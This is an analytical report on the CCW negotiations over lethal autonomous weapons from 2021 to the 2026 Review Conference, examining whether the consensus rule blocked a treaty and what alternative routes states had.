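Pecsteen published a draft report on 22 November. He proposed that the Review Conference record the group's progress in a political declaration and set up a new group for 2022. *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), published by the campaign under its new name, Stop Killer Robots, describes the draft as having two tracks. One was for weapons that states considered unacceptable, and the other was for weapons that they would regulate to ensure human control. The new group would have a mandate to "negotiate an instrument".

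"Instrument" can mean a treaty or something weaker, and Pecsteen openly asked delegations to accept this "constructive ambiguity". Brazil, Chile, Mexico, the African Group and the campaign wanted the mandate to specify a legally binding instrument. The United States said a mandate should not prejudge the outcome, and was among those worried that "instrument" already implied a treaty. Russia rejected the proposal and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

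India, Turkey and the United States called the declaration premature because it went beyond language the group had already agreed, and they wanted to base it on earlier consensus such as the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought a declaration that only repeated the principles would ignore two years of work. Palestine complained that many of the states that called the CCW the only proper place for the subject also refused to negotiate there (Acheson, 2021, *Good faith and ambition need apply*).

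Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists further versions of the report on 6, 7 and 8 December. On the last day delegations removed nearly all the substance, including the two tracks and the proposed mandate. They kept a few paragraphs, one of which says the group considered proposals on how to reflect its work but "no consensus was reached". Pecsteen turned the sections meant for the declaration into a chair's summary, which did not commit the delegations to anything. The group sent the Review Conference no recommendation on a mandate.

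Accounts differ on who was responsible. The campaign blamed the United States, Britain, India and Russia. Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia's opposition as a significant obstacle. A later SIPRI account attributes much of the failure to Russia and a few others, particularly India and Cuba, which opposed most of the draft. Cuba had long supported a treaty, so not every objection to Pecsteen's text came from a wish to prevent new law. The campaign's list omits Cuba, the one case that does not fit a contest between military powers and everyone else.

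### The Sixth Review Conference

The High Contracting Parties met five days later, from 13 to 17 December, under Yann Hwang of France. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked them to agree on "an ambitious plan" for prohibiting weapons that can choose targets and kill people without human interference. Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty International handed Hwang a petition with more than 17,000 signatures.

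The GGE had left the conference no agreed text to work from. The United States proposed spending two years on its code of conduct, but this found little support. Delegations worked out a compromise in closed informal consultations, and one of the conference's committees discussed it in public on 16 December. Acheson (2021) reports in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that almost every delegation that spoke regretted the compromise's lack of ambition. Austria said it did not find the case for "something being better than nothing" very convincing on such an urgent matter. Palestine argued that delay was not neutral, since it gave developers time to work before any rules existed.

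The parties adopted the text the next day. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) reproduces the decision, and the table shows it beside Pecsteen's proposal.

| | Pecsteen's proposal | Mandate adopted for 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Negotiate an instrument" | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| Intended product | An "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems", its legal status left open | Possible measures and "other options related to the normative and operational framework" |
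| Prohibitions and rules | Two tracks, set out in the draft report | Neither mentioned; the group is to take into account "the example of existing protocols" |
| Starting point | A political declaration recording the progress made | The group's earlier "recommendations and conclusions" |
| Next stage | A new group in 2022 | The existing group, for ten days in 2022 |

The most important loss was the verb "negotiate". "Elaborating" measures might include drafting them, and a state could cite the CCW's existing protocols, which are binding, in support of a new one. Russia therefore did not get a simple renewal of the old mandate. The parties also agreed that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group alongside international law, and that it should bring in legal, military and technological expertise. But the group did not have to produce a text, and it still had to adopt its report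 by consensus. Most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty days of meetings.

The US delegation defended the result, saying that disappointment was not failure and that multilateralism meant recognising differences and continuing to work until states could agree. Acheson called the outcome a capitulation to a few military powers, and noted that Russia had objected that week even to mentioning the chair's summary. The American argument would be more persuasive if both sides had made comparable concessions, but the treaty's supporters gave up negotiations and its opponents accepted ten more days of talks.

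In December, sixteen states jointly complained about the use of the veto, which they said a state should invoke "responsibly and seldom". Ten of them, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, were not on the list of treaty supporters that Human Rights Watch published that month. Frustration with how the talks worked had evidently spread beyond the governments that wanted a treaty.

### How many states wanted a treaty

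The campaign and its members spoke throughout the year of a majority, but their figures counted different things. In November 2020 the campaign counted 30 countries that explicitly wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, and more than 65 CCW parties that had endorsed group statements calling for a treaty. After the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* put the number of states calling for a legal instrument at 68. It did not explain the figure, but the earlier count suggests that the 68 also include states that only joined a group statement.

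On 20 December, Human Rights Watch (2021) listed 40 countries that supported the goal and said that dozens more had backed it through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement. The 40 include China, which wanted to restrict only the use of the weapons, and Nigeria, which had signed the CCW but not joined it. The list falls well short of the 63 countries needed for a majority of the 125 parties, so the claim of a majority rests on group statements, as it had in 2018. The goal still had far more support than any alternative, and many of the remaining governments had taken no clear position.

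### The reactions

The campaign said the mandate fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed and accused a minority of states, including Russia and the United States, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel above all. Its arms director, Steve Goose, concluded that countries needed "a different avenue". Amnesty International's adviser Verity Coyle said in *Geneva*, a press release issued as the conference ended, that the CCW had again proved unable to make meaningful progress, and she called on committed states to lead a process outside it.

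Human Rights Watch had already written on 1 December, before the GGE's final session began, that a negotiating mandate was unlikely and that states should be ready to negotiate elsewhere. Governments had now begun to say so too. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) reports that Brazil, Chile and Mexico declared at the end of the meeting that they would consider another route to a binding instrument. Most states nonetheless said they would return to Geneva for the ten days in 2022.

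## Was the consensus rule to blame? The argument and the years since 2021

After the defeat of December 2021, the campaign's argument against the convention was roughly this. Under the consensus rule, any state can refuse a text that the rest accept, so a few governments can hold up a majority. Delegations know this, so they trim a text to what the least willing state will accept. The states that gain from the rule can also block any change to it. Governments that want a treaty must therefore make it somewhere else.

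The talks up to 2021 support most of this, since Pecsteen's draft lost nearly all its substance in a day. But the conclusion also depends on a treaty being worth having without the states that objected to it. Supporters could point to two precedents for that.

### Two treaties made outside the convention

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 and sign a ban. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but it had no veto and the others refused. That December, 122 states signed the ban without the United States.

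Cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, followed a similar path. The CCW's Third Review Conference declined to open negotiations on them in November 2006. Norway then invited willing states to Oslo, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

The CCW went on discussing cluster munitions after the ban. The United States and other large producers wanted a weaker protocol that would have allowed many newer models, and in November 2011 about fifty states refused it because it would have undercut the treaty they already had. Consensus favours whichever side can accept having no agreement, which in 2011 was the side that supported the ban. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have no existing ban to rely on, so a failed meeting harms them more than it harms Russia.

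The two cases resemble this one more in procedure than in substance. Deminers and surgeons had decades of evidence about mines and cluster bombs, and governments knew which objects a ban would cover. In 2021 there was little such evidence on autonomous weapons and no agreed definition. There is more evidence now because armies are deploying these weapons in Ukraine, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). But several armies are now building their plans around autonomy, whereas mines were already an old weapon when armies gave them up.

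Canada and Norway had also offered to lead. Austria hosted a large conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, but by November 2026 no government had invited others to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW.

### The case for consensus

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and some of the states best able to build autonomous weapons object to one. In the views it sent to the UN in May 2024, Japan said it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that rules would work only if the technologically advanced countries took part in agreeing on them, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The outlet adds that if Russia, China and North Korea stayed out of a treaty, it would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

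The landmine treaty shows that this worry is realistic. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave it, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions convention. The United States, which has joined neither treaty, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

But a CCW protocol adopted by consensus also binds only the states that join it, and a government can allow a protocol to be adopted and then never ratify it. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers.

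Governments also defend the rule as a source of legitimacy. UNODA's *Multilateral disarmament has become more contested, complex and challenging* (2026) explains that many of them consider consensus essential to credible outcomes that states will carry out, because disarmament affects national security. This defence assumes that negotiations will produce outcomes, but the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked negotiating body that also works by consensus, has been effectively paralysed since it negotiated the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, according to Toda Peace Institute's *Developing New Mechanisms for Disarmament*. The CCW's last new protocol dates from 2003.

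The states also disagreed about substance, as they had in 2021. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and repeated that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians. The United States preferred a non-binding text because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. A vote could have overruled the United States without changing its position, and it would have been free to ignore the result.

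A different objection came from inside the campaign in December 2021, when Moyes (2021) called complaints about the CCW's procedures "pointless" in *CCW Review Conference will provide a foundation for negotiations*. He still described the consensus rule as a veto for "anyone belligerent enough", and he thought opponents of a treaty used it to keep ambitions so low that the survival of the talks would look like a victory. But he argued that willing states gained nothing by arguing about procedure or blame, which would only make partnerships harder to build. He wanted them to use the meetings to state together that they wanted to negotiate a legal instrument, whatever the meetings decided.

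### The votes in New York

The willing states did much of this in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Its First Committee handles disarmament and votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. The committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
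| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | That the CCW complete its draft elements, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The full Assembly adopted the first three resolutions by similar margins. Austria and twenty other states put forward the 2025 draft. Russia voted against all four in committee, while the United States supported the first two and opposed the last two. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Belarus, Israel and North Korea joined them in opposition in 2026. China abstained.

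These votes are good evidence that the rule matters, since 163 states asked for negotiations in October 2026 and the CCW refused them three weeks later. They are weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding and a government gives up little by voting for such a resolution. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against the resolution, but two EU diplomats named them among the states that resisted binding rules in Geneva that November (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

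### A text everyone could accept

In November 2023 the parties in Geneva gave the GGE the new task of agreeing on the "elements of an instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding, and reporting to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, calls this a "carefully crafted formula". The formula allowed the group to write down the contents of a possible treaty while the United States and Russia could still say that no treaty was under negotiation.

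The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 and revised a single "rolling text" from session to session. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, states that the group had "provisionally found consensus" on a set of formulations, but that nothing was agreed until everything was. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. That was progress, since Russia had spent a night in 2019 denying that autonomy was a key characteristic of these weapons.

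Support for negotiating on this basis grew quickly. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025. In November Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted the statement to the parties' annual meeting on behalf of a group that included France, Germany and Pakistan. The meeting had little chance to discuss it, because delegations skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. By September 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the text, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research arm.

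The text was getting weaker. At consultations early in 2026, some participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) cites a person familiar with that session, who told the *Washington Post* that the United States and Russia had weakened the text by "a thousand paper cuts". The ICRC objected that the group had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. A prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not reach the final version.

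This is strong evidence for the campaign's claim that texts shrink under consensus. Yet the report went further than the 2019 guiding principles. Under the report, states should limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation, and be able to stop or disable a weapon as far as feasible. The anti-tank munition that delegations discussed in 2018, which nobody can call off after release, would probably still be allowed because of the words "as far as feasible". But its users would have to consider limits that were not in the principles, and the United States and Russia had agreed to those limits.

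### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 under Julien Thöni of Switzerland. Governments had three main proposals for the next mandate, one of them from Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee that would discuss it.

| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
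| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument, legal nature left open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The campaign wanted a protocol within a year. It had earlier called any mandate that was less ambitious, or that left the outcome unspecified, "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

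Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The parties never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure, so much of the week's work took place in informal meetings. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union.

Midway through the week, the campaign announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots). A Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026), gives a similar figure of around 100. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up about three quarters of its membership. In August the campaign had counted 130 supporters worldwide, more than the CCW has parties, so that figure must include states outside the convention. The campaign's claim of a majority in 2021 had rested on group statements, but by 2026 there was little doubt that most parties wanted binding rules.

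*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed over the last two days, though Løvold favours a treaty. By Thursday evening delegations had put brackets around every operative part of a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. On Friday night the pro-treaty states gave up the protocol in stages, first for an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" and then for one with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

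Under the adopted decision, the GGE will spend two more years drafting an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. It will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. As before, any state can keep a recommendation out of the group's report. Since 2021 the parties have moved from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" to "an instrument", but they have still not authorised anyone to negotiate.

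The majority therefore lost two phrases to Russia's veto on the last night. The consensus rule's effect before then is harder to judge. The majority had already given up the protocol to win over both Russia and the United States, and other governments that resisted binding rules might have blocked it if those two had not. Some supporters of negotiations also wanted less than a full treaty. France proposed a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument". With a vote, the majority could probably have obtained a mandate for a protocol, but the events of that week can't show whether the military powers would have stayed to negotiate it or how strong it would have been.

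The consensus rule also let any pro-treaty state reject the decision, as the campaign had urged them to do, but none did. A Brazilian diplomat told *Politico* that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

Thöni called the result a significant achievement in a divided world. Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, blamed the consensus principle for an "empty agreement" and asked states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard".

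### Ways around the veto

States could negotiate through the General Assembly or hold their own conference, as they did on landmines. In August 2026 the campaign also described a route inside the CCW. Under Article 8, any party can write to the UN Secretary-General to propose a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views and, if a majority agree (now at least 65 parties), convenes a negotiating conference. The campaign thought the choice of route mattered less than starting negotiations.

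There seem to have been enough states, since the campaign counted 66 parties among those ready to negotiate from the GGE's text. But that group included France and Germany, and states ready to negotiate by agreement may not have been ready to do so over the objections of Russia and the United States. Accounts of the November conference do not mention any state using Article 8. The campaign can fairly blame the consensus rule for the weak mandates, but the rule did not prevent the majority from starting negotiations by another route.

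Article 8 would let a majority call a conference, but a new protocol would still need consensus, so Russia could attend and refuse the text at the end. The majority could then either accept Russia's terms or finish the treaty outside the CCW.
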